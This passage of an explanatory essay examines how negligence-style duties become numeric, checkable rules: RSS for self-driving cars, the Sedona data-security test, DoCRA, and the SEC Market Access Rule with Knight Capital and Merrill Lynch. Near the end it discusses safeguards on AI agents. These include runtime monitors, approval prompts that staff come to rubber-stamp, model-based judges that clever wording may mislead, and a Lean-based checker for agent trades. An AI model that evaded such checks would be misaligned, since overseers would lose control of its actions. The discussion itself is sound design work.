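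This is still progress compared with an instruction to "be careful", because people can see the numbers, argue about them and change them.

### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem about following distance assumes that the rear car has accurate values for the relevant speeds and distances and brakes as specified, and that the car in front never reverses or brakes harder than b₂. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the rules to lane changes, junctions and pedestrians. They argue that there would be no collisions if all road users obeyed the rules.

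RSS is better known for its claim that a car that follows the rules is never responsible for an accident. This is true by definition, because RSS defines the responsible party as one that did not respond as the rules require. The mathematics also implies that when two road users in plain view of each other collide, at least one of them must have broken the rules and is therefore responsible.

When something blocks the view, nobody may be responsible for a crash under RSS. Suppose one car is following another at a safe distance on a highway. The front car swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle, and the following car hits that vehicle. Under RSS, the following car is not to blame, because it was entitled to assume that the driver in front was also keeping a safe distance. To be safe without that assumption, it would have needed a gap of about 45 metres at 30 m/s even with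 very strong brakes, and ordinary highway drivers often keep much less. The car that swerved broke the rules but was not in the collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that there may be "no clear responsibility". Negligence law doesn't require a defendant's car to touch anything, so a court could still ask whether the driver who swerved caused the crash.

For Hasuo, it is a theorem that a car keeping the required distance will not hit the one in front, but the claim that the car has behaved responsibly is "not a 'theorem' in a rigorous sense", because the five common-sense rules have no formal definition. Hasuo still expects compliance with RSS to be strong evidence of responsible behaviour, and hopes it will reduce manufacturers' uncertainty about liability. Whether it does depends on how courts treat compliance, which the proof cannot settle.

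### What closer formalisation revealed

In *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018) restated the RSS rules for a straight road precisely enough to enter into a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical arguments, and found flaws. The original formula assumes that each car knows the others' exact speeds at every moment, but real sensors have delays and errors. It also allows the required distance between cars to shrink almost to zero when the front car is much faster, so the researchers added a minimum. They had to repair the definition of when a situation becomes dangerous, on which blame depends. The original proofs were done by hand, and none of the nine automatic verification tools the researchers considered could express the problem.

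Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, used deontic logic, which deals with obligations and permissions. They left out the rules about limited visibility and avoidable accidents as too vague to formalise, although the original defines both in terms of speeds and positions. Even "right of way is given, not taken" was hard to formalise. One obvious translation forbids a car to proceed unless everyone else has given way. But a car sliding on a wet road cannot stop, so it could comply only by making everyone else give way. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also had to add a duty on drivers as a group to let somebody go, since otherwise all the drivers could obey the rule by waiting forever.

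Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's most serious objection concerns accidents between other people. RSS compares a car with each other road user separately and applies the strictest limit that results. This keeps the calculation fast and prevents the limits from contradicting each other, but it leaves out collisions between two other cars. If a driver keeps braking, the car behind may have to brake as well, and a third car may run into it. In their logic, RSS permits a car to facilitate such an accident even when it could have avoided doing so. The duty of care extends to anyone a driver foreseeably endangers, so RSS does not agree with the law here, which was its first aim, and better parameters would not fix this.

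Each driving situation also needs its own rule and proof, and there are a great many situations. Modern self-driving systems are also so complicated that it is hard to prove they obey any rule. Hasuo's workaround is to let the complicated system drive while a simple monitor checks the safety conditions. When the car is about to violate them, the monitor hands control to a basic controller that carries out the required braking. Engineers then have to verify only the monitor and the basic controller. This runtime monitor has the important advantage of having something safe to do after it intervenes.

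### Who has adopted it

Regulators and standards bodies have mostly adopted the practice of stating assumptions about other road users, rather than the RSS equations. China may have come closest to adopting the model itself. Intel (2019) announced that China ITS, a standards body, had approved a proposal to base a forthcoming safety standard on RSS, and Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* page lists a 2019 China ITS Industry Alliance standard on the safety of automated decisions. Both companies have an interest in the model's success.

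The engineering association IEEE published the standard IEEE 2846 in April 2022. According to Fierce Sensors' *New safety standard governs self-driving cars*, the standard drew on RSS among other sources and is technology-neutral. It lists assumptions that developers must consider, for example that a car in front will brake no harder than some maximum. The draft that IEEE (2022) presented that January has symbols for these limits but no values. It defines "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour as behaviour that is technically possible and has "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence", without specifying a rate. The choice of values matters a great deal, because a literature review for the same project found pedestrian speeds ranging from an average of 1.5 m/s at a crosswalk to a maximum of 12.4 m/s for someone running across a junction. IEEE's *WG*, the web page of the group that wrote the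 standard, lists a 2024 guide to choosing values. According to the page, the standard does not cover perception errors or guarantee overall safety.

Some regulators have chosen numbers. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping has a formula for when a system must avoid hitting a car that cuts in. According to a 2020 presentation at SIP-adus, a Japanese programme on automated driving, the system must do so when the time to collision is more than v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds, where v is the difference in speed in m/s. If the other car is 10 m/s slower, the threshold is about 1.2 seconds, or 12 metres. Like RSS, the formula combines a delay with a braking rate, but the regulators fixed both. Draft German rules quoted in IEEE's presentation also let a car's designers assume that the vehicle in front brakes at no more than 10 m/s², which is a value for b₂.

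The newest international rules rely on an open standard instead. UN News (2026) reports that automated driving must be at least as good as that of a competent human driver, and that manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have manufacturers explain how they apply the concept of a "competent and careful driver", without presuming that any one approach is better than the others. A manufacturer could therefore use RSS in its explanation, but would not have to. The regulation is not yet final. The United Nations (2026) received the draft on 28 July, and it will count as adopted unless enough countries object within six months of notification.

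Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a manufacturer's compliance with RSS would be evidence of reasonable care, but RSS would not define the legal standard.

### Why driving was suited to this

Driving has several features that made the equations possible. Sensors can estimate the positions and speeds that the distance formula needs. The physics is well known, so nobody disputes how far a car travels while braking at 4 m/s². Driving causes few kinds of harm, and nearly all of them begin with a collision, so a rule can aim at preventing collisions. Drivers also share conventions about who gives way and who keeps their distance, which let engineers make definite assumptions about how other people behave.

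An AI agent that sends an email on a company's behalf has almost none of these advantages. It cannot measure how the recipient will react, no law of physics predicts the reaction, and the harm might be to somebody's finances, privacy or reputation. Simpler rules are still possible with only some of the advantages, such as a limit on the size of a share order, which needs little more than a measurable quantity.

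## Data security: the cost-benefit test as arithmetic

Data security is an obvious place to try the Hand formula with real numbers, because its precautions and some of the harms have prices, though it has no equivalent of braking distances. American statutes and regulations commonly require companies to keep personal information reasonably secure, and most leave each company to work out what that means.

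Parties have lost cases because of this vagueness. In 2018 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned a Federal Trade Commission order that required the medical laboratory LabMD to adopt reasonable data security. The order did not specify what was reasonable, so no court could have determined whether LabMD had obeyed it. In 2016 the same court had rejected a negligence claim over a cyberattack because the claimant offered no evidence of the standard of care. But in a 2015 case about the hotel company Wyndham, the Third Circuit held that the statute behind the Commission's powers gave companies fair notice that the probable harm to consumers would be weighed against the cost of better security.

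The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on a Reasonable Security Test* (2021) reviews these cases and proposes a test based on the same comparison. The Sedona Conference is a nonprofit legal research institute, and the commentary's contributors included judges, lawyers and a security consultant.

### The formula

A company's security is unreasonable, under this test, if a different or additional safeguard would have burdened the company and others by less than it would have benefited the claimant and others. In symbols, leaving out the safeguard is unreasonable when

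B₂ − B₁ < (P × H)₁ − (P × H)₂

where:

- B is the burden of the safeguards
- P is the probability of harm
- H is the magnitude of the harm
- subscript 1 marks the safeguards the company had at the time
- subscript 2 marks the alternative

The left side is the extra burden, and the right side is the reduction in expected harm. The main change from Hand's version is the subscripts, which allow for safeguards that remove only part of a risk.

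The burden of a safeguard includes its purchase price, any worsening of the service for customers, and any new dangers it creates. For example, encrypting the traffic between two computers protects the data but may also hide an attack passing between them. If a control slows access to sensitive files, employees may share the files among themselves.

In one of the Commentary's invented cases, a start-up holds mortgage records on about 20 million people. A security test finds a flaw in its software, but the company postpones the repair until a scheduled overhaul, and attackers steal the data. The claimants' expert estimates that an immediate repair would have cost $5,000 and cut the probability of a harmful breach from 12.2% to 1.7%. With harm of $740,000, that reduction of 10.5 percentage points is worth $77,700.

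The company replies that a rushed repair had a 59% chance of shutting down the service for two days, which would cost its clients $35,000 a day. That adds $41,300 to the burden, for a total of $46,300, which is still less than $77,700, so the company's security was unreasonable. The result would reverse, however, if the harm were below about $441,000. The estimated harm of $740,000 is less than four cents per borrower, while the published estimates of breach costs that the Commentary mentions range from $0.58 to $200 per record.

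### What the test leaves out

The Sedona Conference limits the test to whether a company's security was reasonable. The test does not prescribe particular safeguards or determine whether the company owed a duty. Causation, damages and legal fault are also separate questions, so a company can fail the test without being liable. The test can apply even if there was no breach, since a regulator may want to challenge poor security before anyone exploits it.

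Courts should count only risks that the company knew or could reasonably have known about at the time. After an attack, investigators can nearly always name a safeguard that would have stopped it, but the company may still have acted reasonably in not having it.

The formula has no separate term for what the company can afford. If a poor company's service is very valuable to the public, losing that service counts as a burden and may excuse a missing safeguard. If the service has little value, the test can require a safeguard that would put the company out of business.

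Industry custom and legislation affect who has to show whether a safeguard was worth its cost. If a company ignored a customary safeguard and thereby increased the risk, the claimant has shown enough to make the company justify itself. The company can do so by showing, for example, that the safeguard would have cost at least as much as it saved. Following custom helps a company less because, as Hand wrote in *The T.J. Hooper*, a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution.

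Breaking a law that requires a specific safeguard creates a rebuttable presumption that the company's security was unreasonable. The company can rebut this presumption with the same arithmetic where the governing law permits. This approach is more lenient than Cardozo's rule in *Martin v. Herzog*. The Sedona Conference reasons that technology changes quickly and a required safeguard may no longer be worth its cost. But the approach also means that a company's estimate can outweigh the legislature's judgment.

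### An agent that can delete records

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to answer billing questions. The agent's credential, the digital key that gives it access to the database, also lets it delete customer records. A narrower credential would cost $40,000 a year, mostly because employees would have to handle the deletions. If the agent wrongly deleted the records, the harm would be $5 million. The Commentary's formula covers harm from unauthorised access, disclosure or use. Applying it to deletion extends it, but the arithmetic is the same.

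One expert puts the yearly probability of a wrongful deletion at 2% with the broad credential and 0.5% with the narrow one, so the expected harm falls from $100,000 to $25,000. The narrow credential saves $75,000 and costs $40,000, so the test requires it.

Another expert puts the probabilities at 0.8% and 0.2%. With those estimates, the safeguard reduces the expected harm from $40,000 to $10,000. That saves only $30,000, so the company may leave the safeguard out.

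The two experts agree on the cost of the safeguard and the harm a wrongful deletion would cause. Both also think the safeguard would remove three quarters of the risk. They disagree only about how likely a wrongful deletion was without the safeguard. If that likelihood was above about 1.07% a year, the safeguard was worth its cost.

The company's own history can't show whether the annual risk of a deletion is 2% or 0.8%, because those rates mean one deletion every 50 or 125 years on average. Pooled records would help, because 1,000 similar companies would have about 20 deletions a year at the higher rate and about 8 at the lower. But the companies' agents would have to be similar, and the records would go out of date as the models and their tools changed.

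The result also depends on how many years are counted. If the narrower credential cost $40,000 once instead of every year, even the lower estimate would justify it within two years. The Sedona Conference accepts that later years can count and leaves the method to be worked out case by case.

Once the company has chosen the narrow credential, a program can easily check that the agent has no permission to delete anything. It can also check the inequality if somebody supplies the numbers. But it can't determine from any log whether the true risk was 2% or 0.8%. The company has to estimate the risk before anything goes wrong, and it saves $40,000 a year if the estimate is low.

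### Rival estimates

The Commentary acknowledges that a cynic would expect whoever decides the case to choose the probability that gives the desired result. It answers that security professionals have long estimated likelihoods and have published several methods for doing so.

But another of the Commentary's invented cases shows that a shared method may help little. A medical testing company leaves one billing manager's computer less secure than the rest, because its largest client insists on billing software that won't run otherwise. Attackers get in through that computer and steal the test results of 2.5 million patients. The company and the state attorneys general then both estimate the risk with Factor Analysis for Information Risk, a standard technique that calculates a probability from experts' estimates of its components.

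| | Attorneys general's estimate | Company's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly probability of harm, computer as it was | 29.2% | 13.2% |
| Yearly probability of harm, computer secured | 1% | 10.5% |
| Harm to patients | $10 million | $10 million |
| Reduction in expected harm | $2.82 million | $270,000 |
| Burden, mostly profit lost with the client | About $1.8 million | About $1.8 million |
| Was the omission unreasonable? | Yes | No |

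The outcome depends on whether securing the computer would have cut the probability by more than about 18 percentage points. The states estimate a cut of 28.2 points, and the company estimates 2.7. The Sedona Conference does not choose between these estimates, but it suggests that an adjudicator might believe the states if hackers widely knew about the software's weaknesses, or the company if its record of security tests was convincing.

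So the formula narrows the dispute but does not remove it. The parties might otherwise argue about whether the company was careful in general, but now they can look for evidence on whether the reduction was above or below 18 points. An estimate written down before the breach is also harder to adjust later. The company had made one, but it counted only the costs to itself and left out the costs to patients.

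### Harms without a price

Many harms from a data breach are hard to express in dollars. The Sedona Conference counts only harm that local law provides a remedy for, and takes no position on whether that should include distress or loss of privacy. The same security measures can therefore be reasonable in one state and unreasonable in another. Putting a price on every harm can also be risky in court, because jurors react badly to purely numerical risk analysis, according to research cited in the Commentary. Jaeger's experiments on the Hand formula are consistent with that research.

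An alternative is to score harms instead of pricing them. DoCRA Council's *Duty of Care Risk Analysis Standard* (2021), usually called DoCRA, sets out a way of doing this. It is based on three principles. An organisation must consider everyone its risks might harm, it must reduce those risks until nobody would need a remedy, and its safeguards must not be more burdensome than the risks they address. In practice, an assessment goes roughly as follows:

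1. The organisation lists everyone who could be harmed, including customers and the public as well as itself.
2. It describes possible harm under three headings: its mission (the benefit it provides to others), its objectives (its own goals, such as profit) and its obligations (protecting others from harm).
3. It gives each level of impact a number and defines that number in plain language for every party. A 3 for the company should be about as bad as a 3 for its customers.
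4. It draws a line between acceptable and unacceptable impacts, at the same score for everyone.
5. Experts estimate the likelihood of each harm from the available evidence and combine it with the impact, for example by multiplying the two.
6. They score each proposed safeguard on the same scales, to see whether it would be a greater burden than the risk.
7. They repeat the assessment when threats, systems or the people at risk change.

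This corrects the medical company's mistake, because the assessment must include harm to patients from the beginning. The fourth step is weaker, because the draft lets an organisation rely on "assumption on the part of the assessor" instead of asking other people what risk they would accept. The draft also has no rule for a risk that exceeds the acceptable level when every safeguard that would reduce it is more burdensome than the risk itself.

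The Commentary's last invented case uses a scoring method of this kind. A hospital's doctors take tablets to remote clinics, and a four-digit passcode gives access to the records of about 20,000 patients. One doctor leaves a tablet behind, and fraudulent insurance claims follow. A federal regulator argues that the hospital should have required multifactor authentication, a second proof of identity besides the passcode.

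The hospital had scored both likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. Authentication would have cut the risk to privacy from 8 (2 × 4) to 4 (2 × 2), a benefit of 4. But unreliable internet connections could have locked doctors out of the records, raising the risk to patients' health from 5 (5 × 1) to 12 (3 × 4), a burden of 7. The effect on the budget was zero. Since 7 is more than 4, the hospital concluded that leaving out the safeguard was reasonable.

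The regulator objects that the scores are subjective, the formulas are arbitrary, and a 4 for privacy can't be compared with a 7 for health. A one-point change would have reversed the verdict. If the hospital had rated the likelihood of harmful lockouts at 2 instead of 3, the health risk would have been 8 and the burden only 3. Multiplying the scores also gives death, at impact 5 and the lowest likelihood, the same result as a negligible harm that is certain to happen.

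DoCRA's partial answer is to define the scores in advance, apply them equally to everyone and support them with evidence. A hospital that did this could not easily redefine "severe" after a breach, but it could still choose definitions at the outset that favoured the result it wanted. The hospital defended its scores by arguing that putting dollar values on medical education and patients' health would have been no more meaningful and would have sent the wrong message to its staff. The Sedona Conference prefers dollar figures where they exist and takes no position on whether an adjudicator should use scores.

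### The firm behind the standard

The security consultancy HALOCK has a commercial interest in this approach because it sells assessments based on DoCRA. It also acts as an expert witness for regulators and helped the Center for Internet Security write the scoring method in the hospital example. HALOCK is the only charter member named in the draft standard, and it says it donated its intellectual property to the DoCRA Council, a nonprofit. The law firm Foley & Lardner's *HIPAA Risk Analysis 2.0* podcast introduces HALOCK's founder as a contributing author of the standard.

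Chris Cronin has been involved in most of these projects. TechBullion describes him as the standard's principal author, a HALOCK partner and the chair of the DoCRA Council, and he is also one of the Sedona Commentary's contributing editors. Agreement between the documents is therefore weaker evidence for the method than it would be if different people had written them, though this doesn't make the method wrong.

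The standard is also unfinished. The DoCRA Council's page *The DoCRA Standard* still offers the June 2021 draft and lists final board approval as pending. The council's page *The Duty of Care Risk Analysis Standard* directs readers to commercial software and professional services for applying the standard.

### What the settlements required

Regulators have nevertheless used very similar wording. Between April and December 2019, malware on the payment systems of Wawa, a chain of more than 850 convenience stores, collected customers' card details. Customers used about 34 million cards there in that time. In 2022 the Pennsylvania Attorney General announced an $8 million settlement between Wawa and seven attorneys general. They had concluded that Wawa's security was unreasonable, which Wawa did not admit.

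The agreement, filed in Maryland as the Maryland Attorney General's *In the Matter of Wawa, Inc*, requires a security programme with three objectives:

- The safeguards must not expose consumers or the public to harm so likely and so serious that it would need a remedy.
- They may not require Wawa to curtail its "proper objectives", such as profit and growth, or the usefulness of its services.
- Their burden on Wawa must be proportionate to the risk they reduce.

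Taken literally, the second objective is much more lenient toward companies than the Sedona test. Based on the states' estimates, the medical company would have had to adopt a safeguard that reduced its profit by $1.8 million a year. A rule that safeguards may not reduce profit would seem to forbid that safeguard. HALOCK (2022) avoids this result by using the third objective to decide whether a company has met the second, so that only a disproportionate loss of profit counts against a safeguard.

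Many of the agreement's other terms are easier to check. Wawa must assess its risks at least once a year, comply with the payment card industry's security standard, and have an outside professional assess its compliance within a year. However, its security programme must include the listed requirements only "to the extent appropriate based on Wawa's assessment of relevant risks", so the company's own assessment helps determine how much it has to do.

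HALOCK also reports that Pennsylvania's settlements with the restaurant group Earl Enterprises and the clothing retailer Hannah Andersson contain the same three-part test, and that all three settlements refer to DoCRA and the Sedona Commentary. The terms of the Wawa agreement filed in Maryland mention neither, although they clearly resemble DoCRA. HALOCK's description of the other two settlements therefore needs checking against the agreements.

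The Wawa terms are good evidence of what these attorneys general were willing to accept from Wawa, but no court has to apply them to anybody else. The parties settled without a trial, most of the terms expire after five years, and the agreement is not intended for use by third parties in other proceedings. HALOCK goes too far in calling the terms a test that companies can use to see whether their security will satisfy lawyers and regulators.

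A later Pennsylvania settlement put more weight on specific safeguards. Regulatory Oversight's *Cleanup on Aisle 1* (2023) reports that the grocery chain Rutter's agreed to pay $1 million, document a risk assessment and engage independent auditors. It also had to install software updates routinely, keep and monitor logs, and disable accounts after a period of inactivity. A program can check every night for inactive accounts once someone has decided how long that period should be.

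### Who can check the estimates

An honest self-assessment can still fail if the assessors never look at the thing that goes wrong. Before a breach at DNA Diagnostics Center, the company had inventoried its systems and hired testers to try to break in. According to JD Supra, both exercises covered only active customer data and missed old databases that held sensitive information in plain text. The assessors could not have estimated the right probability for those databases in the Sedona formula, because they didn't know the databases existed.

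Outsiders are unlikely to notice such gaps. Tschider (2023), in *Locking Down “Reasonable” Cybersecurity Duty*, notes that companies usually keep their security practices confidential, partly because the details would help attackers. Customers can neither verify a company's precautions nor do much to protect themselves. Tschider proposes a duty with a fixed part based on industry practice and a part that varies with the risks of the situation. The fixed part would limit how far a low estimate could excuse a company, because it would require some precautions regardless of the estimate.

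Other scholars would make companies strictly liable, so that they pay for the harm however careful they were. Tschider reports their argument that insurance could spread the cost, but takes no position on strict liability. Under that rule, a company would gain nothing in court from a low estimate, but it would also pay for attacks that no sensible precaution could have stopped. The Commentary mentions, without adopting, a compromise in which a company that reasonably skips a $100,000 safeguard would compensate the people harmed, up to the $100,000 it saved.

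### Ohio's safe harbour

In 2018, Ohio passed a statute that instead rewards companies for following an established list of precautions. As The Sedona Conference describes it, a company can claim a safe harbour against tort claims if it has "reasonably conformed" to one of the recognised security frameworks the statute specifies. In principle, the company does not have to estimate the probability of a breach or put a monetary value on privacy.

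Because of the word "reasonably", applying the Ohio statute still requires some judgment. A company's programme must suit its size, the nature of its activities, the sensitivity of its data, the cost of security tools and the resources it has. The statute does not rank these factors. The Sedona Conference asks whether a company with highly sensitive data and very little money would be protected if it adopted only part of a framework. Lack of money alone does not excuse a company under the Sedona formula, but it might under the Ohio statute.

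Frameworks also vary in how specific they are. The payment card standard requires particular technical controls, while the Cybersecurity Framework from the US standards agency NIST organises security under broad headings such as "protect" and "detect" and refers to other documents for the details. Even a specific list goes out of date, as the old lists of trust investments did. The Sedona Conference warns that a protection probably won't stay reasonable for long, so a safe harbour needs regular revision.

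For the billing agent, a framework could be simpler to apply than the arithmetic. Security laws often require companies to limit access to those who need it, and an agent that only answers questions does not need to delete records. A rule limiting the agent to the access it needs would require the narrow credential whether the risk was 2% or 0.8%. Nobody would have to trust the company's estimate of the risk, but if the lower figure was right, the company would spend $40,000 a year to prevent $30,000 of expected harm.

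## Securities trading: limits checked before every order

The Market Access Rule requires each stock broker in the United States to turn its own estimates of risk into numerical limits. A program must reject any order that exceeds those limits before the order reaches the market. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees securities markets, adopted the rule, formally Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010.

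### What the rule requires

Before the rule, some brokers let customers such as hedge funds send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name with no checks, which the industry called "naked" access. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which adopted the rule, calculates how much damage a malfunction could do. Trading programs could already place more than 1,000 orders a second. At 1,000 a second, a malfunctioning program that kept ordering 300 shares at $20 would place 120,000 orders worth $720 million if nobody noticed for two minutes. Nobody can review orders at that speed, so the check has to be automatic.

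According to the text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a broker with direct access to the market must have controls "reasonably designed to manage the financial, regulatory, and other risks" of that access. Among other things, these must be reasonably designed to:

- reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital threshold "in the aggregate"
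- reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they seem to be duplicates
- block orders for securities that the customer may not trade
- keep unauthorised people off the trading systems

The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

The rule contains no dollar figures. The SEC rejected a "one-size-fits-all" model and expects each broker to investigate a customer's business, finances and trading patterns, set a suitable limit, record the decision and keep the limit up to date. Some firms objected that this was vague, and one feared that a broker could break the rule by not adjusting its limits finely enough. The rule therefore lets a program check whether an order exceeds the limit, but leaves a regulator to decide whether the limit was reasonable.

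Even measuring how much a customer has at stake takes some judgment. The SEC wants brokers to count orders when they enter the market, because waiting until trades go through could be too late. But some trading strategies place many orders and complete few of them, so a broker may use a statistical model to discount open orders. Suppose a customer has a $1 million limit and $10 million of open orders, of which 5% usually go through. The model counts them as $500,000, and the program lets them pass. If 15% go through on a hectic day, the customer trades $1.5 million even though the program applied the limit correctly to every order.

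The SEC also describes a cruder method that needs no model. A broker can divide a $1 million limit among five exchanges, at $200,000 each. The total can then never exceed $1 million, even if the exchanges' systems share no information. But a customer can't place a $300,000 order on one exchange, even if they have used none of the limit on the other four.

The Market Access Rule is still in force. In 2026 the SEC proposed repealing some other trading rules, and Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026) describes the resulting changes to the Market Access Rule as conforming amendments.

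### Knight Capital

The best-known violation happened on 1 August 2012 at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces it to code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier.

Knight's order router split large customer orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg counted the shares it traded so that it would stop once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

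In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The code reused the flag, or software switch, that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. When trading opened on 1 August, seven servers worked properly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete.

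In 45 minutes the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight's staff looked for the fault while the system was still trading, and at one point removed the new code from the seven working servers, which then began to run Power Peg as well. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion it did not own. It lost more than $460 million.

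Knight had some checks on orders before they reached the router, but the SEC found serious gaps after that point:

- No check compared the orders leaving the router with the orders entering it.
- The firm had no overall capital limit that could stop orders automatically.
- The account that collected the unexplained trades had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not block anything.
- The main risk monitor showed positions only after trades had happened. It sent no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them.
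- A check on prices did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened, including the 212.
- No written procedure required a second person to check new code or told staff when to disconnect a faulty system.

The $2 million limit might have been enough if it could have blocked orders. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so at that pace the account would have reached its limit within the first second.

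Knight also had warnings. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The previous October, the firm had lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk accidentally used test data in the live market. It fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could send mistaken orders.

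The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, in its first case under the rule. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

### How far this resembles negligence

The Market Access Rule imposes a regulatory duty, which is different from a duty of care in negligence. The SEC can enforce it even if nobody has been hurt. The SEC found that Knight had been breaking the rule since at least July 2011, more than a year before the disaster. A negligence claim during that year would have failed for lack of damage.

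Even after the disaster, a negligence claim would have been difficult. Knight suffered the largest loss and couldn't sue itself. Its orders gave some other traders worse prices and some better ones, and American courts often refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial losses.

The two duties are much closer in how they judge conduct. Whether controls are "reasonably designed" depends on the broker's business and risks, just as reasonable care depends on the circumstances. Some of the SEC's reasoning also resembles the Hand formula. The SEC concluded that "a simple double-check" of the new code could have prevented the episode. It did not calculate a probability, but a few minutes of a second technician's time would have cost very little compared with a possible loss of hundreds of millions of dollars.

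The regulatory duty also covers paperwork that would rarely matter in a negligence case. Knight's chief executive certified that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, when he should have certified that its controls did comply. The SEC accepted that the wording was an unintentional drafting error, but it was still a violation. In negligence, a claimant would have to show that the wording caused the loss.

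### Limits too high to matter

Merrill Lynch had automatic blocks on its orders, but it set many so high that they rarely applied. For one stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, it allowed orders of up to 5 million shares, about three months of normal trading. The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) reports that other limits were as high as 25 million shares. Merrill cut those to 50,000 after the investigation began.

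Mistaken orders passed these checks and disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014. *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*, an account of the case on the law blog SEC Actions, gives two examples. In one, a customer wanted to trade 200,000 shares of Tyco over a day, but a trader sent the whole order at once, and the price rose 4% in under two seconds. In the other, Merrill used the wrong algorithm to sell 381,020 shares of Qualys, and the price fell more than 99% in under two seconds. Both orders were under the limit of 5 million shares, but a limit of 50,000 would have stopped them.

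Merrill did review its controls and found that they were working as expected, which was true in the sense that the program would have rejected an order for 6 million shares. The reviewers never considered whether the limits were low enough to be useful. The managers of the trading businesses had chosen many of these limits, and a tight limit would have delayed their orders. Merrill paid $12.5 million without admitting or denying the findings. This was then the largest penalty under the rule, slightly more than Knight's, although Merrill's errors were much smaller.

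Limits that adjust to each stock are usually more sensible than one fixed number of shares, but a broker can still set them too high. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures* describes a firm that allowed orders of up to 500% of a stock's average daily volume and later reduced this to 30%. For Merrill's thinly traded stock, 30% would have been about 23,700 shares. FindKnowDo's *Firm Settles FINRA and NYSE American Charges for Market Access Failures* describes another firm whose limits were as high as 5,000% of prior volume and applied only to orders worth more than $1 million. FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is the brokerage industry's own regulator.

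Since the rule sets no numerical limits, regulators look for outside benchmarks. In the Nasdaq Texas case, the exchange noted that the firm's program allowed prices up to 5% away from the market for shares above $50, while the exchange's own guideline treated a 3% difference as a sign of a clear error. The firm had given no reasonable explanation for the higher figure.

Regulators also look for written reasons for the limits a broker sets. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Fines Firm Over Deficient Documentation on Risk Controls* describes a firm that had no records explaining how it had chosen its limits, some of which FINRA concluded appeared too high. This makes it risky for a broker to choose a convenient number without justifying it. But written reasons can still be bad, as the rival estimates in data security showed.

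These problems are still common. FINRA's guidance for brokers, *Market Access Rule*, continues to list unreasonable order limits and capital thresholds among the failures FINRA finds.

### Warnings that people can ignore

Some controls, which brokers call hard blocks, reject an order outright. A soft block only warns the trader, who can override the warning. A British case from 2022 shows that a soft block may achieve little.

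Banking Dive reports that a Citigroup trader meant to sell $58 million of shares but accidentally created an order for $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm that sold in portions, and about $1.4 billion was sold before the trader cancelled the order. Sweden's main share index fell by nearly 8% in five minutes.

According to the Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited*, the trader received 711 alerts in one pop-up window that showed only the first 18 lines. Sixty-five were hard blocks, and the trader could override all the others without scrolling down to read them. The system had no hard block on the total value of an order. Such a block would have stopped the entire mistake.

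Companies that ask an employee to approve an AI agent's riskier actions are relying on a soft block too. If most of the requests are harmless, the employee may soon approve them without reading them.

### The Lean-Agent Protocol

*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes the Lean-Agent Protocol, named after Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. The protocol would turn each trade an AI agent wants to make into a statement, and block the trade unless the computer can prove that statement.

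The broker first prepares its policies:

1. Compliance staff write a policy in ordinary English.
2. Aristotle, an AI model from the company Harmonic that specialises in mathematical proof, translates the policy into Lean.
3. Lean checks that the code is valid. If it is not, Aristotle revises it until it is, and the system stores the result.

The system then checks each trade as it comes:

4. The agent proposes an action, such as buying 50,000 Apple shares.
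5. A separate program intercepts the request and adds the relevant facts, such as how much capital the firm has available.
6. This program turns the request into a mathematical statement that the trade satisfies every stored policy.
7. The Lean kernel, the small core program that checks proofs, tests the statement. If the proof succeeds, the order goes to the market. If it fails, the system blocks the order and logs the reason.

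The main advantage is that the Lean kernel, rather than a language model, performs the last step. It always gives the same answer for the same statement and policies. Many existing safeguards use a second model to judge the first model's proposed actions, and clever wording may mislead both.

But ordinary software can also compare an order with a limit and give the same answer every time. Formal proof is more useful for showing that a whole set of rules has some property. Rashie's best example is Cedar, Amazon's language for deciding who may access what. Amazon used Lean to prove that a rule forbidding access always overrides a rule permitting it, whichever the computer reads first.

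Little evidence supports the protocol so far. Rashie reports no tests of how accurately Aristotle translates financial policies. The first stage of the proposed rollout would measure this accuracy by comparing the system's decisions with those of human reviewers, without letting the system block anything.

Rashie's claim that a check takes about 5 microseconds comes from Amazon's work on Cedar, where that was the average time a Lean model of Cedar took to evaluate an access request. Checking a trade may take longer, especially if the program first has to collect current prices and positions from several systems.

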